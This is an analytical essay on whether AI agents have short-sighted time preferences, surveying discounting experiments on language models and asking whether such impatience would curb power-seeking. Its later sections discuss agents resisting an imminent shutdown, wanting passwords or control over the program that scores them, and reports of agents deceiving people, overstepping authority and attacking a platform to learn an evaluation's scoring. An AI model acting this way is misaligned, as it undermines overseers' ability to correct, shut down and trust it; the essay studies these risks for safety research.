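Hunger, ageing and the drawbacks of having children late don't apply to AI agents. To the extent that these cause human impatience, human present bias gives us little reason to expect the same impatience in AI. The risk of losing a reward does apply, but an agent that discounts only for risk still cares about the future and would wait if waiting were safe.

The cause that applies best to AI agents is probably the one Dasgupta and Maskin use to explain the pigeons, that an urge can outlast the conditions that made it useful. Developers often limit how many turns an agent can take in training. If the agent doesn't know the limit, its chance of a reward could disappear at any step, like the blackbird's berries. It might learn to settle for a quick, adequate result and keep doing so later, even when it knows it has weeks to work.

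Such an agent would foresee the better result without being motivated to wait for it. It might show present bias or just steady impatience, depending on what it had learned. Developers who noticed the habit could try to remove it by training the agent with more generous limits.

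## What time preferences have AI systems shown?

Researchers have mostly tested language models for impatience by asking whether they would take some money now or more money later. The answers vary so much that it is hard to call them a preference. According to *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 ranked options by date and compared amounts only when the dates were the same. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that every model in its tests discounted money more steeply than people do. By 2026, several newer models looked much more patient than people on a standard questionnaire.

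### Money now or later

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to sixty months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that a model would treat as equal to $1,000 now. If that amount was $2,000 for a one-year delay, for example, the delay had a weight of 0.5. The weights for OpenAI's GPT-4o closely followed a hyperbola, and an exponential curve fitted them badly. The hyperbola also fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

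Mazeika and colleagues take the hyperbolic curve to mean that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But the curve's shape doesn't show that, because a hyperbola can be very steep. With k = 0.2 a day, money a year away is worth only 1.4% as much as money now. They also left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to form a curve. A hyperbola may have nothing to do with waiting, since Enke and colleagues found a similar curve when people valued money that shrank in steps without any delay.

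Every choice in this experiment included money now, so it can't show whether a model's preference would change as the date of a reward approached. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a more suitable test. The test offers a model a smaller reward now or a larger one later, then moves both rewards far into the future to see whether the model's preference reverses.

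Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested how easily a prompt could change a model's patience. They told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then gave them choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. The answers could imply discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible shift was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Some models gave the same answer in every trial regardless of the prompt, and others answered the same question inconsistently. The two models that shifted most may simply have been good at following instructions.

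In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied how long a model would have to wait for money and how much extra it would get for waiting. Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wanted less extra money for longer waits. It valued gambles almost exactly as a textbook would recommend, so it wasn't simply bad at reasoning about money. The larger Qwen3-8B wanted more for longer waits, as people do, though it hardly discounted for short ones. It seems more likely that the smaller model handled the delays badly than that it cared more about money the further away it was.

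### One model, two discount rates

The most detailed study of a model's time preferences comes from Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They gave Qwen3-4B and several other models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between money today and more money later. All of the models had a daily discount rate (k) below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. At Qwen3-4B's rate of 0.0025, money a year away has a weight of 0.52, compared with 0.17 at the human rate.

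The researchers also measured the two Qwen models by changing the later amount in each question until the model switched its answer, up to twenty times the immediate amount. They then repeated this with the models reasoning step by step before answering.

| | k from questionnaire | Mean k from switching points | Median k from switching points | Questions with a switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
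| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.076 | 0.018 | 26 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, step by step | – | 0.043 | 0.037 | 10 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.084 | 0.057 | 8 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, step by step | – | 0.086 | 0.046 | 12 of 27 |
| People | 0.013 | – | – | – |

Qwen3-4B's mean k was thirty times as high by the second method as by the first. Even the second method's median, which a few extreme answers can't distort, was slightly above the human figure. So whether the model is more or less patient than people depends on which method is used.

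The smaller model was less willing to wait when it reasoned step by step. It turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, explaining that the $31 would provide immediate access to money. Its mean discount rate (k) fell, but only because the average leaves out questions where the model never switched to the later payment.

The larger model became very patient when it reasoned step by step, but mainly when the researchers told it to answer as a heroin user. In that role, it chose the later money on 22 of the 27 original questions, with explanations such as "Delaying gratification might help me stay focused on my recovery." It even chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. The heroin users in the original human study, however, were about twice as impatient as other people. The model seems to have been playing someone in recovery, perhaps based on descriptions in its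 training data.

The written reasoning didn't reliably determine the answers either. Playing the same role, Qwen3-4B explained why it would prefer $14 today and then chose to wait. In another case, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait when the later amount was $925, even though it gave almost the same argument for taking the money today both times.

### A deadline that rules out one option

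Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could take a deadline into account. Each model answered 960 questions about whether to invest for $20,000 in six months or for a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some questions set a deadline of one, two or five years, which only the six-month option could meet.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B, chose the ten-year option 47 per cent of the time with a one-year deadline, 50 per cent with two years and 53 per cent with five. These rates are close to half because the model almost always chose whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same option in at most 6 per cent of cases. The original Qwen3-4B did worse, choosing the ten-year option 55, 82 and 92 per cent of the time with the same deadlines.

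Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose correctly 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude models switched abruptly to the larger sum when the deadline reached ten years, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that they used a crude rule. But the larger sum arrived at exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned correctly would switch there too. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though not Claude Opus 4.7, often chose by position when the deadline was twenty or fifty years, which is better evidence of a crude rule.

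This test measures whether a model uses what it knows about consequences, so it bears more on foresight than on motivation. A model fails by choosing the more distant reward, so failure is not a sign of impatience.

Without a deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the larger sum 96 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 94 per cent and GPT-5.4 88 per cent. Choosing it doesn't require much concern for the future, because growing $20,000 into $100,000 over nine and a half years is a return of about 18 per cent a year. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the larger sum 94 per cent of the time when it was presented second and 17 per cent when it was presented first, so its 55 per cent average doesn't describe a preference.

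### Changing the answers from inside

Researchers can also shift a model's answers by altering its internal activity. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) recorded Qwen3-32B's internal activity as it processed short-term and long-term answers to the same questions, and calculated the difference between the two averages. They then added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model gave advice about taking money now or later.

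Without interference, the model recommended waiting, on average, when the later payment was at least about 2.7 times as large as the immediate one. This threshold fell to 1.1 with the strongest push towards the long term and rose to 8.3 with the strongest push towards the short term. The effect was largest for payments ten years away. The model always recommended taking the money now when pushed towards the short term, even if the later payment was a hundred times as large, but it recommended waiting for less than 1.8 times as much when pushed towards the long term, a return of no more than about 6 per cent a year. Random changes of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects.

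Rios-Sialer and colleagues got a similar result in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, raising the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. So these models contain something that affects how they weigh time in their answers, but it may not be time preference alone. In Mráz and Shenk's examples, a short-term answer to a system failure is to contain the damage, and a long-term answer is to redesign the system to prevent another failure. The long-term answer is also more abstract and thorough.

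Mráz and Shenk then had the model plan 180 trips. A moderate push towards the long term made the plans pass more common-sense checks, and a push towards the short term made them pass fewer. The strongest long-term push also made the plans worse, probably because it disrupted the model's output overall. These results give some support to the objector on LessWrong who doubted that anyone knew how to separate caring about the long term from thinking about it. But the moderate push may have mainly made the model more thorough, which would improve its plans even if it didn't care more about the future.

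### Why these answers are weak evidence of motives

*Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) finds that people answer hypothetical questions about money much as they answer questions with real payments, so using hypothetical questions to study people is not necessarily a problem. But a person who imagines receiving $50 has been spending money for years and knows what it is good for. A language model that chooses $50 now doesn't spend it and loses nothing if it never arrives.

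The models may also be imitating their training data. A hyperbolic curve could come from economics textbooks or stories about impatient people, and larger models may fit it better because they reproduce human behavior better. Financial advice is another likely source. Qwen3-4B generated a warning about inflation when the wait was only seven days, which seems to be sensible advice about long-term investments repeated where it doesn't apply.

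When a model's answers change with the order of the options, they are hard to attribute to any motive. *EconEvals* (2025) therefore reports how competent and consistent a model is alongside how patient it looks. That helps identify meaningless patience figures, but even a consistent model might only be showing what it would recommend, just as a financial adviser can tell clients to save without saving anything himself.

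### How long a task can agents complete?

An agent's behaviour during a long task is better evidence, because its choices then affect the task. Researchers usually measure a task's length by how long it would take a person. According to Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) in *The Horizon Gap*, the standard measure is the length of task an agent can complete at a fixed success rate, such as 50 per cent. This length has grown roughly exponentially over recent generations of models, and by late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Chen and colleagues caution that the tasks may not be comparable across generations, and that success on benchmarks may not carry over to messier work.

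This measures the capability horizon, but the result depends on both the model and the software around it, which stores the agent's notes, retries failed steps and may restate the goal. Chen and colleagues report that the same model can complete longer tasks when this software is better. An agent that finishes a week's work because a program keeps restating the goal relies on that program as the mason relies on his employers to plan his part of the cathedral.

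Failures are also hard to interpret, because an agent that has forgotten a rule can look very much like one that never cared about it. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a hundred dependent steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time, however much it cares about the result. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 3,100 attempts by agents using GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and robot tasks, and found that failures of planning and memory became dominant as the tasks got longer.

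### Short-sighted conduct without short motivation

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents reasoning step by step often take the next step with the best immediate score. Suppose an agent rates the left of two doors at 0.6 and the right at 0.5, but there is nothing behind the left door and a reward of 100 behind the right one. The agent goes left, and would do so even if the reward were a million, because what lies behind the doors doesn't affect the scores. If the agent looked one step past each door before choosing, it would go right.

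Wang and colleagues prove that the loss from choosing this way can be arbitrarily large, and that keeping several paths open doesn't always prevent it. For example, an agent that keeps only the five paths with the best scores so far will discard the path to the reward if it ranks sixth.

They also had a small model answer questions by following links between facts. Some first steps were traps that scored well but led away from the right answer. When the model chose one step at a time, it often fell into these traps and rarely recovered. Simulating what would follow each step helped it avoid them. Forcing the model to take a correct first step made all the methods perform equally well, and forcing it into a trap made them all fail. On several benchmarks, a fuller version of this lookahead often let the small model outperform GPT-4o reasoning step by step.

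The agent at the doors never weighed a near reward against a distant one, though it might look impatient to someone watching. Kleinberg and Oren's agent has a complete map and still goes wrong, so looking further ahead wouldn't help it. This suggests that if an agent behaves differently once it can see the later consequences, its problem was foresight.

The lookahead experiments don't quite establish this for language models, because the method both simulates later outcomes and adds up their value for the agent. An agent that had already foreseen those outcomes but given them no weight would also have improved.

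### Separating foresight from motivation

To tell foresight and motivation apart, an experimenter could first check that an agent correctly predicts a delayed effect, then see whether it will do work now to avoid it. Suppose an agent looks after a simulated company's computers for sixty days, with a fixed number of minutes for work each day. On day 5 it finds a fault that takes 10 minutes to fix. If it ignores the fault, it will have to do a 20-minute repair, due later that day in some runs and on day 35 in others. The experimenter asks a copy of the agent what will happen if it ignores the fault, and compares the answer with what the simulation will do.

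| Predicts the later repair? | Fixes the fault if the repair is due today? | Fixes it if the repair is due on day 35? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Poor foresight |
| Yes | No | No | General failure to act on what it knows |
| Yes | Yes | No | Short motivation |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No sign of short motivation at these costs |

The repair times matter because an agent would put off this fix only if its β were below 0.5. The experiment could detect a bias as mild as the average person's, with a β of about 0.85, only if the later repair took less than 12 minutes. The experimenter would also need to distinguish present bias from steady discounting, for example by asking the agent in advance to schedule a fix for day 20 and checking whether it delays the fix when that day comes.

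The experimenter would also have to rule out other explanations. An agent that expects to be replaced before day 35 has a good reason to ignore the fault, so it must know that it will still be in charge. It may also discount by the number of steps it takes instead of by simulated days, so the experimenter should vary steps and days separately. And an agent told to minimise repairs over all sixty days may look ahead only because of that instruction. Leaving the instruction out of some runs would show how much it contributes to the agent's patience.

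Researchers don't seem to have run this experiment, but some have compared what agents know with what they do. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a test in which a model repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. Trying an unfamiliar option may bring a smaller reward now but provides information that is useful later. Before choosing, the model had to calculate a score for each option that included a bonus for unfamiliarity. Models gave a correct rationale for 87 per cent of decisions, but still favoured the best option they had already tried over the one with the highest score. This resembles short motivation, but a model can calculate the scores correctly without predicting the later benefits of exploring.

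Agents can also fail to act on what they know when no delay is involved. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an OpenAI model moving through a small maze, where it had to collect a key and open a door. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall, which impatience can't explain. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs about the maze from its internal activity, and inferred how much it valued each position from its moves. By their measure, reasoning before each move reduced the mismatch between belief and action by about 40 per cent. However, the inferred values predicted only 45 per cent of the model's moves after reasoning, so they are a rough guide to what it valued.

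The closest test to the one described here is *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), which put four models in charge of ordering stock for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as port congestion, failing suppliers and changes in demand, from weekly reports. Each week they placed an order and wrote down their reasons, so the researchers could compare a model's beliefs with its actions.

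All four models identified between 84 and 88 per cent of the problems, usually in the week the problems began, but their scores varied far more. On a scale where 0 is the score of a simple rule that ignores all the warning signs and 1 is the score of a statistical method using the same reports, GPT-5.4 scored 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5 0.49, Grok 4.5 −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro −0.23. Grok and DeepSeek noticed problems slightly sooner than the other two models.

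In the scenarios with long disruptions, the models ran short of stock in 34 to 43 per cent of the weeks when they had correctly identified a problem. The severity of the problems caused some of these shortages, since the models ran short less often in weeks when they missed a problem. An order placed weeks earlier could also cause a shortage.

Present bias is a poor explanation for the mistakes that Deb and Krishnan describe. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had been out of stock for two weeks and still ordered nothing, because it counted 104 units stuck behind a congested port as incoming stock. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 more units when it already had 117 in transit and was selling about 20 a week. A model that neglected the future would be unlikely to order so much to guard against later shortages.

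The prices in the simulation support the same conclusion. At normal rates, shipping a unit by sea costs $4 immediately and about $3 in holding costs over the next three weeks, while running short of a unit costs $20. Ordering a unit that will be needed therefore costs $4 now and saves about $17 later. An agent that correctly expected a shortage would order the unit if 17β was more than 4, which means a β above about 0.24. Even a severely present-biased person would usually have a β higher than that.

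The models might have identified the congestion without predicting how their orders would affect it. Identifying a problem takes less foresight than predicting the effect of one's own response. Deb and Krishnan's simulation could test this directly if each model also had to predict, before ordering, how much stock it would have in three weeks under each option.

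## Would short motivation keep a capable AI agent from seeking power?

Gaining power, like ordering stock, usually means giving something up now for a benefit later. An agent spends time, money or goodwill to get computers, access or allies. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would all seek means like these. An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to count grains of sand could both use more computers, and neither could pursue its goal if someone switched it off.

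Bostrom's statement of the thesis doesn't mention time, but a resource helps an agent only if its benefits arrive while the agent still cares about them. Discounting reduces the weight of later benefits but not of what the agent must give up now to get the resource. A short-motivated agent should therefore find fewer resources worth acquiring, though how many fewer depends on the kind of short motivation.

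### What the theorems assume about patience

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version of instrumental convergence. Their agent moves between a limited number of states, each with its own reward, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, which works like δ. They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

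POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the current state, and V(s, γ) is the discounted total reward if the agent acts as well as possible from now on. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change which state it is already in. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps the result from becoming infinite as γ approaches 1.

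In their main example, the agent can enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or one of two pairs of states. It can stay in either state of the right-hand pair indefinitely, but in the left-hand pair it can stay in only one state and must leave the other after each visit. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2 and the right-hand pair a power of 2/3, whatever the discount factor γ. The power of the left-hand pair falls from 0.67 when γ is close to 0 to 0.58 when γ is 1, because a patient agent can lose reward by having to leave a state, while an agent that cares only about the next step does not.

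Some of Turner and colleagues' theorems hold for every discount factor. If one action leads to an exact copy of the options that another action leads to, plus further options, the action with more options is optimal for most sets of rewards. "Most" here means that, across all the ways of reassigning any given set of rewards among the states, at least as many make the action with more options optimal as make the other action optimal.

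The copy has to match step by step, so the larger group of options must be available as soon as the smaller one. The agent doesn't have to wait longer for the extra options, which is why impatience makes so little difference to these theorems. But the preference can disappear when γ is 0, because an agent that looks only at the next state is as likely to go left as right if all the rewards come from the same distribution.

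The more widely applicable results, including the one about shutdown, assume that γ is 1 and that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach, so most sets of rewards make it optimal to stay alive. But this agent is about as far from short motivation as an agent can be, because nothing temporary affects an average over an unlimited future. It would accept any finite loss for a slightly better permanent position.

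Turner and colleagues show that an action which strictly increases power when the discount factor γ is 1 also does so when γ is slightly lower. They leave to future work how often such actions are optimal for an agent that discounts a little. Their claim that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture, and it covers only γ close to 1. So we can infer little from the theorems about an agent that discounts steeply and must give something up now for a later benefit.

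In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the theorems show AI agents to be dangerous, even if the agents are patient. Power might help with many goals, but few agents might pursue it. Even if many did, they might not go as far as permanently disempowering humanity. Money is useful for almost anything, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

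One of Thorstad's objections is that the theorems support the wrong premise. They suggest that agents will avoid shutdown, which matters most if an agent is already doing something harmful. Also, power in the formal sense is just the ability to achieve one's goals, so even an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it.

Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting method, most sets of rewards would send the agent to Dreamland, which would give engineers an easy way to make it safe. A defender of the theorems could reply that a sensible agent would value all these states about equally. But then the number of states is also a poor guide to how the agent would value shutdown.

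The remaining objection is to reassigning the rewards, since developers don't assign an agent's values at random. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would be dangerous with the two numbers swapped, but that doesn't mean they could easily have turned out that way. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) criticizes the theorems for assuming almost nothing about the people who design the agents.

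These objections seem right about the theorems, since a count of reassigned rewards isn't the probability that training will produce an agent with those rewards. But the objections don't show that trained agents won't seek power. Thorstad points out that GPT-4o, when asked, refused to give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. That shows the model can recognise a terrible plan, but the maze experiment illustrated that a model can describe a situation correctly and then act as if it hadn't.

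*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more supportive of instrumental convergence but finds limits to what the thesis can predict. It proves that no measure of power can rank all of an agent's options, and argues that the thesis is most useful for predicting behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A short-motivated agent would seek such power only if it also expected to benefit soon, and gaining that much power would probably take a long time.

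### A resource that pays off slowly

The theorems leave out what an agent must immediately give up to acquire a resource. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit now for a resource that yields 0.1 units at every later step, forever. An agent that didn't discount would recover that unit after ten steps.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per step values all future yields at 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.9. Acquiring the resource is worth −0.1 to it, so it declines. An agent that cares fully about the next five steps and not at all about later ones counts only 0.5 units of yield. Acquiring the resource is worth −0.5 to this agent, so it also declines.

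A present-biased agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 values the future yields at 0.7 × 0.1 × 99 = 6.93, so acquiring the resource now is worth 5.93. Acquiring it at the next step is worth 0.7 × 0.99 × (9.9 − 1) = 6.17. Waiting one step reduces the felt cost by 0.31 and loses a yield the agent values at only 0.07.

| Agent | Value of acting now | Value of acting next step | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
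| Steep constant discounting (0.9 a step) | −0.10 | −0.09 | Declines |
| Five-step cutoff | −0.50 | −0.60 | Declines |
| Present-biased and naive | 5.93 | 6.17 | Always plans to act at the next step |
| Present-biased and sophisticated | 5.93 | 6.17 | Acts within four steps |
| Present-biased, sophisticated and able to bind itself | 5.93 | 6.17 | Commits now to acting at the next step |

The naive agent faces the same comparison at every step, so it postpones forever. The sophisticated agent knows it will be tempted to postpone again. It values acting after four steps at 5.98, slightly more than acting now, but values acting after five steps at only 5.92, so it will wait only if it expects to act within four steps.

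Knowing this doesn't tell us exactly when the agent will act. It could act immediately or wait until any of the next four steps, as long as it expects to follow through. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, find the same ambiguity in a similar problem. They treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, and show that these games can have several stable solutions with different rewards. They see this as another reason to build agents that don't change their minds.

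So human-like present bias delays power-seeking without removing the motive for it. The naive agent never acquires the resource, so it may look as safe as an agent that doesn't want it. But it keeps postponing only because the offer stays open on the same terms. If it learned that this was its last chance, acting would be worth 5.93 to it and waiting would be worth nothing, so it would act immediately. It would also act immediately if the resource yielded more than about 0.44 units a step, because it would then lose more by missing one step's yield than it would gain by delaying. The steep discounter and the agent with a five-step cutoff would turn down the original offer even if it were their last chance.

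Their refusal depends on the numbers. A constant discounter would accept with any discount factor above about 0.91, and an agent with a cutoff would accept if its cutoff were longer than ten steps. If acquiring the resource meant giving up 0.4 units instead of 1, both agents in the table would accept. Steep discounting or a cutoff can therefore remove the motive for investments that pay off slowly, but not for those that require little sacrifice or pay off quickly.

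The length of a time step also matters. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per second hardly cares about the next minute, but one with a discount factor of 0.9 per year still gives an outcome ten years away about a third of its full weight, so it has plenty of reason to acquire resources.

### Would an agent keep its short motivation?

A developer who relied on short motivation for safety would want it to last even if the agent could rewrite its own program. Self-modification affects the three kinds of short motivation differently.

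An agent whose cutoff moves forward with it can postpone a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. At each step it can collect a reward or move on, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. The next reward is always larger, so the agent keeps moving on and never collects anything. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 would move on twice and then collect the reward of 3/4.

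Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proves that under certain assumptions, an agent with constant discounting won't choose to change its goals or its discount factor. A new decision procedure would be better by the agent's current standard only if it chose a better action in some future situation. But the current procedure already chooses the best action in every situation by that standard, and constant discounting keeps the standard the same over time. An agent that discounts steeply therefore has no reason, by its current standard, to become patient, even if patience would eventually make it far richer.

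A sophisticated present-biased agent has a reason to remove the bias from its later choices, like the people who lock up their savings. If it did, its later self would value the resource at −1 + 9.9 = 8.9 and acquire it at the first opportunity. Self-modification would turn an agent that tends to procrastinate into one that patiently accumulates resources.

The agent with a five-step cutoff would change in the opposite direction, by fixing its cutoff at the end of the fifth step. It would then have less and less future to care about, and once that step ended it would have no reason to acquire anything.

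A present-biased agent may still fail to bind itself. If it is naive, it sees no need to. Its developers may have given it no way to change its own program or make commitments it can't break. Committing may also take effort now. In the illustration, committing to act at the next step is worth only 0.24 more than acting now. If the effort of committing outweighed that gain, the sophisticated agent would do better to acquire the resource immediately, so failing to bind itself wouldn't make it any safer.

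*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects more generally that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to its ends. On this view, a present-biased agent that lets its patient plan lapse may not be irrational at any point. But even if rationality doesn't require the agent to bind itself to the plan, it may still want to, because when it chooses, it values the binding plan more than the alternatives. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also finds that even agents with randomly selected desires would be somewhat biased towards choices that preserve those desires.

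Steep discounting may not last either. Hibbard assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program. Suppose a lender could inspect the program and offered an immediate loan only to patient agents. A steep discounter might make itself patient to get the loan, and would then value many resources it had previously ignored. Developers could also make the agent patient by retraining it to be better at long projects.

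Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, find that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of a change and judges them by its current goals. They describe a chess-playing agent that discovers it can replace its goal of winning with one that is always fully satisfied. If the agent judged the future by the goals it would have then, it would make the switch and stop trying to win.

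An agent could make the same mistake about discounting. If it earned 1 unit of reward at every step, starting now, the total would be worth 10 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 with a factor of 0.99. An agent that used its future factor of 0.99 to judge a change from 0.9 would think the change had made it ten times better off, even though the same rewards are still worth 10 by its current factor.

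### When near-term aims are enough

Short motivation also does little to stop an agent from resisting an imminent shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that being shut down before achieving a goal makes success less likely, whether the goal takes an hour or a century.

Suppose each agent in the illustration is earning 1 unit a step and learns that someone will shut it down before the next step. The steep discounter values the future earnings it would lose at 9 units, and the agent with the five-step cutoff values them at 5. Both refused to give up 1 unit for a permanent resource, yet either would give up several to keep running. If the shutdown were fifty steps away, the steep discounter would give up at most 0.05 units to prevent it, and the other agent would give up nothing. An agent like this gives developers little trouble if they announce a shutdown well in advance and carry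 it out between tasks, but it may resist if they interrupt a task.

The same applies to other kinds of power. An agent with an hour to finish a task may want more computing power, someone's password or control over the program that will score its work. All of these can help it within the hour, so it doesn't need to care about next year to want them.

Evidence from AI systems up to mid-2026 is what we would expect from agents with short motivation, but it doesn't establish that they have it. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Agents with long-term aims might behave the same way if they had no good opportunity to gain lasting power, or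 expected to be caught.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how an evaluation's scoring worked. Hundreds of agents took part, and their separate runs together formed joint projects that lasted for days.

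Short tasks can add up to a long project even if none of the agents involved cares about the whole. Suppose a company uses a new agent every week to expand its business. Each agent cares only about its score at the end of the week, which depends partly on how many customers, contracts and computers it leaves for the next agent. After a year, the agents may have acquired more than any of them wanted for its own purposes, because the scoring rule kept the expansion going from one agent to the next.

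An immediate reward can make a slow investment attractive to a short-motivated agent. The agent with the five-step cutoff valued the resource at −0.5. If the company gave it a reward of 0.6 as soon as it acquired the resource, it would value the deal at 0.1 and accept, even though it still gave no weight to payoffs after the cutoff.

Trade can do the same. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and no present bias would value the resource's future yields at 9.9, so it would pay 3 units for it. The steep discounter could then acquire the resource for 1 unit and immediately sell it for 3. If there are patient buyers, short-motivated agents may gather resources as eagerly as anyone, though they will tend to sell them to agents or people who care about the long term.

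A chain of short-motivated agents is probably easier to stop than a single agent that cares about the whole project. If the company decided to end the expansion next month, this week's agent would have no reason to resist unless the decision affected its score this week. An agent that wanted the business to keep growing for years would have a reason to resist as soon as it heard about the decision.
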